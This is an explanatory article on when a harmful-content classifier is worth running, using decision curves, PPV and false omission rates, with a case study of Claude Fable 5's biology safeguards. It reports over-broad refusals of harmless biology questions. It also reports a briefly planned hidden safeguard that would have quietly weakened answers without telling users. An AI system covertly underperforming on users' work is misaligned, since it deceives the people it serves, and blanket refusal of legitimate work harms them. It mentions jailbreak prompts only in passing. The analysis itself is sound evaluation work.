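# When a harmful-content classifier beats allowing everything or blocking everything: accuracy, calibration and base rates

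## What the classifier decides, and the two default policies

A harmful-content classifier is a model that reads what people ask an AI system, or what the system answers, and flags the cases likely to do harm. AI companies run such classifiers alongside their main models, chiefly to keep people from getting help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Every classifier misses some dangerous requests and stops some harmless ones, so an operator has to decide whether to use one. Without a classifier, the operator can let every request through (allow-all) or refuse every request (block-all). A classifier that does worse than even one of these policies is not worth running.

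A clinic with a model that predicts who will fall ill faces the same choice. It can treat the patients the model picks out, treat everybody, or treat nobody. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) calls comparing the model with the last two policies a "sanity check", since the clinic could have followed either of them without a model. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, works out exactly when a model passes that check. Hoessly writes only about patients, so applying the result to requests extends that work. The algebra still holds, because it uses only counts of right and wrong verdicts.

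Anthropic has used policies close to both defaults. When it released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it adopted a nearly block-all policy for one subject: it "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked" (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic reasoned that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that a crude block there let it release the model for everything else. At the same time, it adopted a policy close to allow-all for a different group. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it announced that a small set of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers would get the same underlying model, under the name Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. In August, Anthropic replaced the biology block with a retrained classifier, which cut biology interventions by about 85% in the company's tests.

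A request that Fable 5's classifiers stop usually goes to a weaker Anthropic model, so "blocking" often means a worse answer rather than no answer. The main model can also decline a request on its own, whatever the classifier decides. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, tell developers to distinguish classifier blocks from the model's own refusals. OpenAI also runs classifiers on top of its models' trained refusals, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Under allow-all, therefore, no classifier stops anything, but the model may still refuse some harmful requests.

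### From a score to a flag

Most classifiers compute a score and then convert it into a verdict. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works when the classifier is a language model. The operator gives the model the text and tells it to reply with one of two words, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before replying, the model computes a numerical weight for each word. The score is the exponential of the "unsafe" weight divided by the sum of both exponentials, which gives a number between 0 and 1. The operator picks a cutoff, and the classifier flags every request that scores at or above it. A flag is the classifier's positive verdict, and it triggers a refusal or a switch to another model.

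The classifier flags more content as the cutoff falls. At a cutoff of zero it flags everything, which is the block-all policy, and at a cutoff above its highest score it flags nothing, which is allow-all. The two default policies are therefore the extreme settings of any classifier, and the question is whether some setting in between does better than both.

A production system can have more than one cutoff. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to guard its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe, a detector that reads the main model's internal activations and needs very little compute, scores every exchange. If that score passes a first cutoff, a separate classifier that needs more compute also scores the exchange, and the system averages the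 two results with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. During a month of real traffic starting in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. Only the final decision counts as a flag here, because passing the first cutoff leads to a second check and does not otherwise affect the user.

Operators choose the cutoff in different ways. In the experiments leading up to that system, Cunningham and colleagues chose cutoffs at which their classifiers would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that, for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, the company deliberately included a "safety margin" of requests it knew were probably benign, to miss fewer dangerous ones. Neither method necessarily puts the cutoff at the decision threshold, t, which is the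 probability of harm above which blocking a request is better than allowing it. The cutoff is a classifier score, and it equals t only if the scores are true probabilities and the operator sets it there.

### Four outcomes and five rates

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 requests arrive and 100 of them are truly harmful. The classifier's verdicts then fall into four groups.

| | Harmful requests (100) | Harmless requests (99,900) |
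|---|---|---|
| Flagged (1,089) | 90 true positives | 999 false positives |
| Not flagged (98,911) | 10 false negatives | 98,901 true negatives |

Everything else in the analysis is a ratio of these counts. Five of these ratios have names, and some have more than one because medicine and machine learning developed their terms separately.

| Rate | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (π) | Share of all requests that are harmful | 100 of 100,000, or 0.1% |
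| Detection rate (sensitivity, recall) | Share of harmful requests that the classifier flags | 90 of 100, or 90% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless requests that the classifier flags | 999 of 99,900, or 1% |
| Positive predictive value, PPV (precision) | Share of flagged requests that are harmful | 90 of 1,089, or 8.3% |
| False omission rate | Share of unflagged requests that are harmful | 10 of 98,911, or 0.01% |

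The base rate depends on the deployment context, such as a consumer app or a platform for biologists, because each has its own users and requests. The detection rate is the chance that the classifier flags a harmful request, and the false positive rate is the chance that it flags a harmless one. PPV is the chance that a flagged request is harmful, and the false omission rate is the chance that an unflagged request is harmful. An operator deciding what to do with a flagged request needs PPV, because they can see the flag but don't know whether the request is harmful.

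This classifier blocks only 1% of harmless requests, but 92% of the requests it blocks are harmless. The first figure is its false positive rate, and the second means its PPV is 8%. The two measures are easy to confuse, and confusing them here would be a serious mistake.

Readers often can't answer either question from published figures. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and Cunningham and colleagues reported that their classifiers flagged 0.05% of queries. Both figures include correct and incorrect flags. They also aren't comparable with each other, because a session can contain many queries and Fable 5's classifiers cover far more subjects. Reported improvements have the same limitation. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) relayed Anthropic's figure of roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions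 per session for some users. That is good news if most of the flags that disappeared were wrong, but the size of the drop doesn't show whether they were. For the biology update, Anthropic did check that the retrained classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content.

Companies tend to judge a classifier against the category it is supposed to catch. Anthropic, writing about the later Fable 5.1, describes false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". By that standard, blocking a virologist's question about growing a pathogen for a vaccine is not a false positive, because Anthropic means to block dual-use virology whoever asks. It is less clear how to count requests in the safety margin, which Anthropic also means to block but which its August post on biology counts as false positives. To decide whether a classifier is worth running, an operator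 should count a request as harmful only if that particular request would contribute to harm, which makes blocking the virologist's question an error. A false positive rate measured by the company's standard can therefore be lower than the one the operator should use in that decision.

### Getting PPV from the other rates

Developers usually know the detection rate and the false positive rate first, because they can measure both on a test set that people have already labelled. Getting from there to PPV also requires the base rate. Write d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate. Harmful requests make up a share π of the traffic, and the classifier flags a share d of them, so true positives make up dπ of all traffic. By the same reasoning false positives make up f(1 − π). PPV is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two, which is Bayes' formula:

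PPV = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

With the numbers above, dπ is 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009, and f(1 − π) is 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.00999. The ratio is 0.0009 / 0.01089, or 8.3%, as in the direct count.

The formula is easier to remember in terms of odds. Before the classifier runs, the odds that a request is harmful are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by d/f, here 90, but they start so low that the result is still only 90 to 999, or about one harmful request for every eleven harmless ones.

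Because of the same dependence, PPV measured on a test set can be misleading. The people who build a test set choose how many harmful examples to include, often half or more, which is a far higher share than in real traffic. OpenAI makes a related point about the deliberately difficult conversations it uses to test GPT-6 Astra: "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic". That warning concerns the main model's own behaviour, with no classifier running, but it applies at least as strongly to a classifier's PPV.

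A classifier can also be seen as sorting one pile of requests into two, flagged and unflagged. Hoessly shows algebraically that the base rate is always the average of PPV and the false omission rate, weighted by the sizes of the flagged and unflagged piles. If harmful requests are more likely to be flagged than harmless ones, the flagged pile has a higher proportion of harmful requests than the original pile, and the unflagged pile has a lower one. In the example, one request in a thousand is harmful in the original pile, about one in twelve in the flagged pile, and about one in ten thousand in the unflagged pile.

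The sorting is all that separates the classifier from the two default policies:

| Policy | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless requests let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow-all | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99,900 |
| Classifier | 90 | 10 | 999 | 98,901 |
| Block-all | 100 | 0 | 99,900 | 0 |

Compared with allow-all, the classifier changes only what happens to flagged requests, blocking 90 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones. Compared with block-all, it changes only what happens to unflagged requests, allowing 98,901 harmless ones and 10 harmful ones. Whether the classifier is better than either policy depends on how bad it is to miss a harmful request relative to blocking a harmless one, which error counts don't measure.

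### Accuracy, calibration, or two conditions

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. In the example, the classifier is right 98,991 times in 100,000, so its accuracy is 99.0%. Calibration is a property of the scores. A classifier is calibrated (statisticians say "moderately calibrated") if, for every score r it gives, a share r of the requests with that score is harmful. For example, three in ten of the requests that score 0.3 should be harmful. Engineers sometimes use the word differently. When Cunningham and colleagues write that they calibrated a classifier to a 0.1% refusal rate, they mean that they adjusted the cutoff, which does not change how closely the scores match true probabilities.

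Neither accuracy nor calibration guarantees the other. Squaring all of a calibrated classifier's scores, along with its cutoff, leaves every verdict and therefore the accuracy unchanged. But it ruins the calibration, because a score of 0.9 becomes 0.81 while the requests that received it are still harmful 90% of the time. Conversely, a classifier that gave every request in the example a score of 0.001 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling requests apart. Liu and colleagues found a milder version of the first case when they tested nine guard models, the open classifiers of the time. On a set of jailbreak prompts, which are inputs written to get around safeguards, the WildGuard model reached 92.8% on the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and detection rate, but its confidence differed from its actual rate of correct answers by an average of 34.9 percentage points.

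A single summary score can also hide how often a classifier flags harmless prompts. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) reports a guard model that comes within one F1 point of the strongest open competitor while flagging fewer than half as many harmless prompts. Someone choosing between the two by F1 would see almost no difference, but their users would quickly notice how many more harmless prompts the competitor flags.

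Hoessly's result suggests that an operator deciding whether to switch a classifier on needs to check only two conditions at the decision threshold t that applies in the deployment: PPV must be above t, and the false omission rate must be below t. The classifier in the example meets both for any t between about 0.01% and 8.3%, even though more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong. Calibration at every threshold is a more demanding standard. It would let the operator take the scores at face value however serious each kind of error is, but the guard models that Liu and colleagues tested were a long way from meeting it. An operator could instead run the classifier if it gets more verdicts right than allow-all and block-all do, but that rule counts a missed request about a weapon and a blocked homework question as equally serious mistakes.

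## How the costs of errors set the decision threshold

An operator looking at a single request doesn't know whether it is harmful, and can at best put a probability on it, p. Let B be the gain from blocking a harmful request instead of allowing it, and C the loss from blocking a harmless one. On average, blocking gains pB and loses (1 − p)C. It is therefore the better choice when pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

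p > C / (B + C)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, t. In odds form, t/(1 − t) = C/B. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the operator can set the threshold by deciding how many blocked harmless requests would be as bad as one missed harmful request, without putting a monetary value on either error.

Doctors answer a similar question when they decide whom to test. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) suggests asking a urologist how many men they would biopsy to find one high-grade prostate cancer. A urologist who answers "no more than ten" accepts up to nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, so C/B is 1/9 and the threshold t is 10%. Someone who would block up to 99 harmless requests to stop one harmful one has set t at 1%.

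The ratio of B to C can change whether a classifier is worth using. The classifier in the running example flags 90 of 100 harmful requests and 999 of 99,900 harmless ones. The table gives each policy's total gain over allowing everything, in units of C, for three invented values of B.

| B | t | Allow-all | Classifier | Block-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9C | 10% | 0 | −189 | −99,000 |
| 99C | 1% | 0 | 7,911 | −90,000 |
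| 9,999C | 0.01% | 0 | 898,911 | 900,000 |

Even when the classifier's errors stay the same, the best policy depends on how much worse it is to allow a harmful request than to block a harmless one. If it is only nine times as bad, the operator should allow everything. At 99 times, using the classifier is clearly best. At 9,999 times, blocking everything is slightly better than using the classifier, because the ten harmful requests that the classifier misses outweigh the 98,901 harmless ones that it lets through.

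### The threshold is a judgement, the cutoff a setting

The threshold t depends on how bad each kind of error is, so it can't be determined from the classifier alone. The cutoff is the score at which the system starts blocking requests, and an engineer sets it. Vickers and colleagues tell doctors to use the same number for both, which works when a model's output is a true probability. Suppose instead that a guard model's scores run high, so that only 1% of requests scoring 0.6 are harmful, with a larger share above that score and a smaller share below it. An operator whose t is 1% should then set the cutoff at 0.6. A cutoff of 0.01 would block many requests whose probability of harm is well below 1%.

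Costs can also change while the classifier stays the same. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.1 because that model was more capable at cyberattacks than Fable 5. This fits the formula, since a more capable model raises B, which lowers t, so the operator should flag requests it would previously have let through. Yet Anthropic also reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. It had made the classifiers more precise and had begun to let the model look for software vulnerabilities. The number of flags is therefore a poor guide to t, because a better classifier or a narrower policy can reduce flags even as t falls.

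### Each action has its own threshold

B and C depend on the action taken, so t does too. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (2019), illustrate this with a drug that cuts a patient's risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients a serious side effect, which they assume is as bad as a heart attack. Treatment breaks even for a patient whose risk is 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%, even with the same patients and prediction model.

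For an AI company, the obvious milder action is to pass a flagged request to a weaker model. Suppose refusing loses 1 unit of value when the request is harmless and gains 99 when it is harmful, so the threshold t for refusing rather than allowing is 1%. Suppose falling back to a weaker model loses only 0.1 on a harmless request and averts half the harm of a harmful one, a gain of 49.5. Fallback then beats allowing when p, the probability that the request is harmful, is above 0.1 / (49.5 + 0.1), or about 0.2%. Moving from fallback to refusal loses another 0.9 on a harmless request and gains another 49.5 on a harmful one, so refusal beats fallback only when p is above 0.9 / (49.5 + 0.9), or about 1.8%.

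| Probability that the request is harmful | Allow | Fall back | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | **0** | −0.05 | −0.90 |
| 1% | 0 | **0.40** | 0 |
| 5% | 0 | 2.38 | **4.00** |

The original 1% threshold no longer applies when fallback is available. Refusing a request with a 1.5% chance of being harmful is better than allowing it, but falling back is better than either. An operator who can both refuse and fall back therefore needs two cutoffs, one between allowing and falling back and one between falling back and refusing.

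The value of fallback depends on how much harm switching to the weaker model averts. If it averted only a tenth of the harm, at a tenth of the cost of refusing, the thresholds for fallback and refusal would both be 1%, and fallback would never be the best choice. If it averted nine tenths at the same cost, refusal would be worthwhile only above 8.3%. When Fable 5 came out, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. If that is right, fallback averts most of the harm and there is little reason to refuse outright.

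The harm done by an unnecessary fallback also depends on how the user reaches the model. In Anthropic's own apps, the switch to the weaker model is automatic and visible. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the app then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, so one false positive can affect a whole conversation. Developers who use Fable 5 through the API get a refusal unless they have set up fallback on every request. The same false positive can therefore do more harm in a developer's product than in an app, which calls for a higher t.

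Anthropic briefly tried a safeguard that users couldn't see. It planned to make Fable 5 less effective on requests about building frontier AI models, without telling the user, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It dropped the plan within 48 hours after an angry reaction. Anthropic chose a hidden safeguard because outsiders can probe a visible one to learn what triggers it, so a visible one has to be broader and catches more harmless requests. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argued that the hidden version was still worse, because far more than 0.03% of users would wonder whether the company was sabotaging their work. The formula omits this harm to users whom the secret penalty never affects, because C includes only the damage done to harmless requests that the classifier flags.

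### Biology questions on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic changed its policy on biology requests in 2026 as its classifier improved. For earlier models, it had blocked only a narrow set of requests about biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5 on June 9, it sent almost all biology requests to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic said it no longer trusted the narrow block because well-resourced groups might seek the model's help with very dangerous research, and because models had become better at real scientific work. The underlying model had, for example, outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

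Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) has more evidence about the size of B. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the three non-specialist teams outperformed every specialist team. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI. The sample was small, and the task was beneficial. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the company's threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

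Anthropic also said it didn't wait for a better classifier because it estimated that refining the safeguards first would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. Harmful biology is hard to tell from useful biology. For example, the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on snake venom components that make blood pressure crash.

The formula shows what must be true for such a policy to be worthwhile, although Anthropic did not present this as a calculation of t. If an operator falls back on every biology request, the policy's PPV is the base rate of harm among biology requests. If one biology request in a million were harmful, falling back on all of them would beat allowing all of them only if averting that one harm outweighed 999,999 needless fallbacks. That may well be true of a biological weapon, particularly when each needless fallback still gives the user a decent answer.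 The policy would be much harder to defend if those users all got refusals.

The day after the launch, Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported in The Register that customers were having harmless questions refused. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* described a backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz called the range of biology questions that set off the classifier "sometimes comically" broad. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* sharply criticized the launch as a whole but was milder about the biology and cybersecurity filters, which it judged frustrating though consistent with Anthropic's stated views.

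Anthropic reported at launch that safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure covers all subjects together, so it can't show how often biologists lost access. A biologist might trigger them in nearly every session while most programmers never did. Mowshowitz defended the policy by arguing that without the classifiers, Anthropic would not have released the model at all, and users would have had Opus 100% of the time instead of 5%. In effect, he compared the classifiers with blocking everything across all subjects, and they win that comparison easily. The 5% figure doesn't help show whether they also beat a narrower block on biology.

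For the classifier it introduced in August, Anthropic consulted internal and external experts and rewrote its rules for what to block, adding detailed exceptions for benign uses. It then generated training data from the new rules and retrained the classifier. Anthropic had previously come close to blocking all of biology. The new classifier mostly allows everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, but Anthropic still comes close to blocking all questions about professional research, sending those on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. This was still the arrangement for Fable 5.1, although verified researchers can apply for fuller access.

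Anthropic has described its reported cut of about 85% in two ways. In August, the company applied the figure to all biology fallbacks, which would include correct ones. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* instead describes classifiers that fire 85% less often on benign questions about elementary biology and medicine. Under the first description, if every fallback that disappeared was a mistake, PPV rose by a factor of 1/0.15, or about 6.7. With the invented costs above, fallback beats allowing everything only if PPV exceeds 0.2%. A rise from 0.1% to 0.67% would cross that threshold, but a rise from 0.01% to 0.067% would not.

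Anthropic did not publish the PPV before or after the change, or the false omission rate. Its help page lists biology among the subjects with the lowest false positive rates in September 2026, but gives no figures. The most useful figure would be the share of harmful requests among those that the new classifier allows and the old one blocked. The update was an improvement if that share is below t for fallback. Anthropic's check that the new classifier still generally catches harmful content is some evidence that the share is below t, but "generally" could cover quite different miss rates.

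### Disputes over the two costs

Harmful requests vary enormously in severity, from someone asking for a crude phishing email to someone asking how to make a virus spread faster. A single B can account for this if it is an average that includes rare catastrophes. Suppose most harmful requests have a B of 9C, but one in 10,000 has a B of a million C. The average is then about 109C, and t drops from 10% to 0.9%. But this average is only right if the classifier catches the catastrophic requests as often as the ordinary ones. If it catches phishing and misses virology, stopping each request it catches is worth only 9C, and the correct t is still 10%. Operators can avoid this problem by running separate classifiers for separate dangers, each with its own B, as Anthropic does for biology and cybersecurity.

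Another objection is that the formula ignores who bears the losses. In medicine, the patient suffers both from an unnecessary biopsy and from a missed cancer, so a doctor can adjust t to that patient's wishes. An AI company can't let users choose their own t, because the people who would suffer from a biological attack are mostly not the ones asking the questions. The formula adds up gains and losses across everyone, so it would give the same t even if all the losses fell on a few thousand biologists. No choice of B and C removes this limitation, but the company can reduce the burden, for instance by offering a good fallback model or by not charging for blocked requests. Some of C may also fall on people other than users. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that the company's most capable model blocks life-science research tasks, which would harm future patients if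 it delayed a medicine.

A company weighing only its own interests would set the threshold t wrong, though it is hard to say whether too high or too low. It loses customers over false positives and bears only a small part of the damage from an attack, both of which push t up. But a single attack traced to its model could ruin the company, which pushes t down.

B is the expected harm averted by blocking one harmful request, which is usually far less than the harm of a catastrophe such as a pandemic. Setting B to the full harm of a pandemic would make t practically zero, and the model would block everything. But most harmful requests would not lead to a catastrophe even if the model answered them, because the person may lack a laboratory, fail at a later step, or find the same information elsewhere. Suppose a catastrophe is a billion times as bad as a needless block, and answering one harmful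 request in 100,000 would tip an attempt from failure to success. B is then 10,000C and t is about 0.01%. Both inputs are guesses, and someone who thinks the chance is a hundred times higher will get a t about a hundred times lower.

A classifier can beat block-all even when t is very low. In the running example, block-all was slightly better at 0.01% because the classifier missed ten harmful requests. If it missed five and still flagged the same number of harmless requests, its false omission rate would fall to 0.005% and it would be better than block-all. So a low t raises the standard a classifier has to meet, and block-all is the sensible policy until one meets it. Anthropic did roughly this with biology between June and August, although without the missing figures nobody outside the company can tell whether the August classifier met the standard.

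### When nobody agrees on t

People may still disagree about B and C, and so about the threshold t, but Vickers and colleagues argue that they often don't need to agree. Vickers and colleagues plot each policy's net benefit against t, in a graph called a decision curve, and look for the range of t in which one policy is best. Net benefit is the number of true positives per request, minus the number of false positives per request multiplied by t/(1 − t). The multiplier converts false positives into the same unit as true positives. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (2024) sets out the comparison for medical models. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero by definition, and the net benefit of treating everybody comes from the same formula, with every patient counted as positive.

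In the 2016 paper, 25 of 100 men have high-grade prostate cancer. If doctors used a new marker to decide whom to biopsy, they would biopsy 72 of the men and find 22 of the cancers. Compared with biopsying everyone, they would miss three cancers and spare 25 men an unnecessary biopsy. At a t of 10%, biopsying everyone has a net benefit of 16.7 cancers per 100 men and using the marker has a net benefit of 16.4, so the marker is slightly worse. The two curves cross at about 11%, where missing three cancers is as bad as doing 25 unnecessary biopsies. Above that, the marker is better. A doctor can use this result without knowing their exact t, as long as they know whether it is above or below 11%.

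For the classifier in the running example, the curve shows a net benefit per 100,000 requests of about 80 at a t of 1%, equivalent to stopping 80 harmful requests without blocking any harmless ones. Net benefit falls to 37 at 5% and reaches zero at 8.3%, above which allow-all is better. Below about 0.01%, block-all is better. The classifier is therefore the best of the three policies if stopping one harmful request is worth more than about 11 needless blocks and less than about 9,890. Two people could differ by a factor of several hundred on that value and both still want to run the classifier. A plot for rare misuse should have a logarithmic axis for t, since a linear axis would squeeze everything below 1% against the left edge.

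Vickers and colleagues justify plotting t from 5% to 20% by quoting a urologist who reasons from existing medical practice. About 5% of 70-year-old men have high-grade cancer, and nobody biopsies nearly all men that age, so t can't be below 5%. Few patients would refuse a biopsy if their risk were above 20%, which sets the upper limit. An AI company can reason in the same way. If it would rather run a service without a classifier than close the service, its t must be above the base rate of harm in that service's traffic, because block-all beats allow-all when t is below the base rate.

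Hoessly warns that net benefit on a decision curve becomes arbitrary when t is not anchored to real harms and benefits "for the specific action and setting". Otherwise, a developer could always find some range of t in which its classifier looks good. A range that is reasonable for refusals may also be far too high for fallback. In their later guide, Vickers and colleagues argue that if nobody can say whether a 40% risk is high or low, nobody can use the model to make a decision, and there is no point in evaluating it. An operator that switches on a classifier has already made that judgement, at least roughly, even if it has not written down a value for t.

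## Why precision at the threshold decides whether the classifier helps

The two conditions for running a classifier, a PPV above t and a false omission rate below t, follow from the definition of net benefit in a few lines of algebra.

Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, match net benefit to the "utility of the method", an average profit per prediction that the logician Charles Sanders Peirce introduced in the nineteenth century. Vickers and Elkin gave net benefit its present form in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They thought that measures of accuracy ignored the consequences of errors, and that full decision analyses often required extra data. Their method requires only a value for t and the data set used to test the model.

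Zhou, Zhe and colleagues (2021) later rewrote net benefit in terms of PPV in *A relationship between the incremental values of area under the ROC curve*, near the end of a paper mostly about other measures. Hoessly (2026) used that formula in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, the journal version of the paper, to state when a model beats each default. Hoessly writes, "We do not introduce a new decision metric", and the mathematics is elementary, but the result is useful because an operator can estimate both rates by checking samples of flagged and unflagged requests.

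### Against allow-all

Let s be the share of all requests that the classifier flags. A share PPV of those requests is harmful, so true positives make up s × PPV of all requests, and false positives make up s × (1 − PPV). In these terms, net benefit (NB) is:

NB = s × PPV − s × (1 − PPV) × t/(1 − t)

Taking out the common factor s/(1 − t) gives:

NB = s/(1 − t) × [PPV × (1 − t) − (1 − PPV) × t]

Multiplying out the bracket gives PPV − PPV × t − t + PPV × t. The two products cancel, which leaves:

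NB = s/(1 − t) × (PPV − t)

Allow-all has a net benefit of zero. Since s and 1 − t are both positive for any classifier that flags something, the classifier beats allow-all exactly when PPV is above t.

This is the same rule as for a single request, with PPV as the probability of harm. The flagged requests may include some obvious attacks and many innocent questions, but the gains and losses add up, so only the average matters.

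Scaled up to 1,000,000 requests, 1,000 of them harmful, the running example has 900 true positives and 9,990 false positives, with the same PPV of 8.3%. At a t of 1%, the identity gives a net benefit of 0.01089/0.99 × (0.0826 − 0.01), or about 0.0008 per request (799 per million). At a t of 10%, the net benefit is about −210 per million, so allow-all is better.

At a t of 1%, the classifier's net benefit of 0.0008 is 80% of the greatest possible. Rousson and Zumbrunn point out that net benefit can't exceed the base rate, which is 0.001 here, and that only a perfect model reaches that maximum. The value is small because net benefit is measured in harmful requests stopped, and few requests are harmful.

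Zhou and colleagues also interpret (PPV − t)/(1 − t) as the average benefit per person treated, which here becomes the average benefit per blocked request. When t is 1%, this benefit is 0.073, so blocking about 14 flagged requests is worth as much as blocking one harmful request and no harmless ones, even though most of the 14 are harmless.

### Against block-all

Moving from block-all to the classifier changes what happens only to unflagged requests, which make up 1 − s of the traffic. Write FOR for the false omission rate. A share 1 − FOR of the unflagged requests is harmless, and letting each of them through gains t/(1 − t). The remaining share, FOR, is harmful, and letting each of those through loses 1. The classifier's lead over block-all is therefore:

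NB − NB(block-all) = (1 − s) × (1 − FOR) × t/(1 − t) − (1 − s) × FOR

Taking out (1 − s)/(1 − t) gives:

NB − NB(block-all) = (1 − s)/(1 − t) × [(1 − FOR) × t − FOR × (1 − t)]

The products of FOR and t cancel, as before:

NB − NB(block-all) = (1 − s)/(1 − t) × (t − FOR)

If the classifier leaves at least one request unflagged, it beats block-all exactly when the false omission rate is below t. In the example, the classifier lets through 989,010 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones per million, so block-all wins only when t is below about 0.01%. At a t of 1%, the classifier's lead over block-all is 989,010/99 − 100, or 9,890, per million requests.

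An operator that currently blocks everything may find it more natural to measure gains from that starting point. Rousson and Zumbrunn's "net benefit for the untreated" does this by counting the harmless requests let through and subtracting the harmful ones let through, weighted by (1 − t)/t. Block-all scores zero, and the classifier in the example scores 979,110 per million at a t of 1%. Multiplying that score by t/(1 − t) gives 9,890 again, so whenever the classifier beats block-all on one version, it also does on the other.

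### Usually only one condition is in doubt

For any classifier that does better than chance, the base rate lies between the false omission rate and precision (PPV), so an operator rarely has to worry about both conditions. If t is above the base rate, the false omission rate must be below t, and only precision is in doubt. In the example, harmful requests make up 0.1% of all traffic and a smaller share of what the classifier allows, so for an operator whose t is 1%, whether the classifier helps depends only on its precision.

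If t is below the base rate, PPV is certain to be above t, and the classifier's harder task is to beat block-all. t can be this low when the harm is catastrophic or when a service attracts many malicious users. Hoessly shows that PPV can still serve as the test, but it must be higher: the classifier beats block-all if PPV is above t + (π − t)/s. At a t of 0.05%, half the base rate in the example, the required PPV is 4.6%, and the classifier's PPV of 8.3% is high enough. At a t of 0.005%, the required PPV rises to 8.7%, and the classifier no longer beats block-all.

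If a rule flags requests at random, the flagged and unflagged requests contain the same share of harmful ones as the traffic as a whole. The rule therefore does worse than allowing everything when t is above the base rate, and worse than blocking everything when t is below it. A classifier can beat both defaults only by separating harmful requests from harmless ones, and it beats both when t is between its false omission rate and its PPV.

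Doctors used a similar rule decades before decision curves. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter in a book on assessing medical technology, describes a model by Pauker and Kassirer in which a test is useful only if its result can move the probability of disease across the treatment threshold. The chapter's example is a man with typical angina, who has a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises that to 98%, and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most physicians would start treatment at a probability well below 76%, so they would treat him whatever the result. For such patients the test's false omission rate is 76%, which is above t, so treating everyone is the better policy.

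In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer also account for the risks of the test itself. They derive one probability below which doctors should withhold treatment without testing and another above which they should treat without testing. The two conditions for a classifier leave out the drawbacks of running it, because net benefit in its basic form doesn't count the computing power a classifier uses or the delay it can add to every answer.

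Vickers and colleagues include such costs by asking how many tests a doctor would do to find one true case if the test were perfect, then subtracting one divided by that number from net benefit. Suppose an operator would run a perfect classifier on at most 10,000 requests to stop one harmful one. The cost is then 0.0001 per request, and the range of t in which the classifier in the example is the best policy shrinks from about 0.01–8.3% to about 0.02–7.4%. If the limit were 1,000 requests, the cost would be 0.001 per request, which is more than the classifier's whole benefit, so the classifier would never be better than allow-all.

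### Scores that aren't probabilities

Hoessly considers models that predict a probability for each patient, and counts a patient as positive if that probability is at least t. But both proofs use only the four counts of right and wrong verdicts, so they hold for any rule that flags some requests and not others, including a guard model with badly distorted scores, a list of forbidden words or a human reviewer. They also hold exactly in any sample, although rates measured in a small sample may differ noticeably from the rates in future traffic.

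The prostate cancer marker from Vickers and colleagues shows this well because it gives only a positive or negative result. Three of the 28 men with a negative result had cancer, a false omission rate of 10.7%, so the marker's curve crosses the curve for biopsying everyone at about 11%. Its PPV is 22 out of 72, so it would be better than biopsying nobody up to a t of 30.6%. Working out either limit doesn't require estimating a probability for any individual man.

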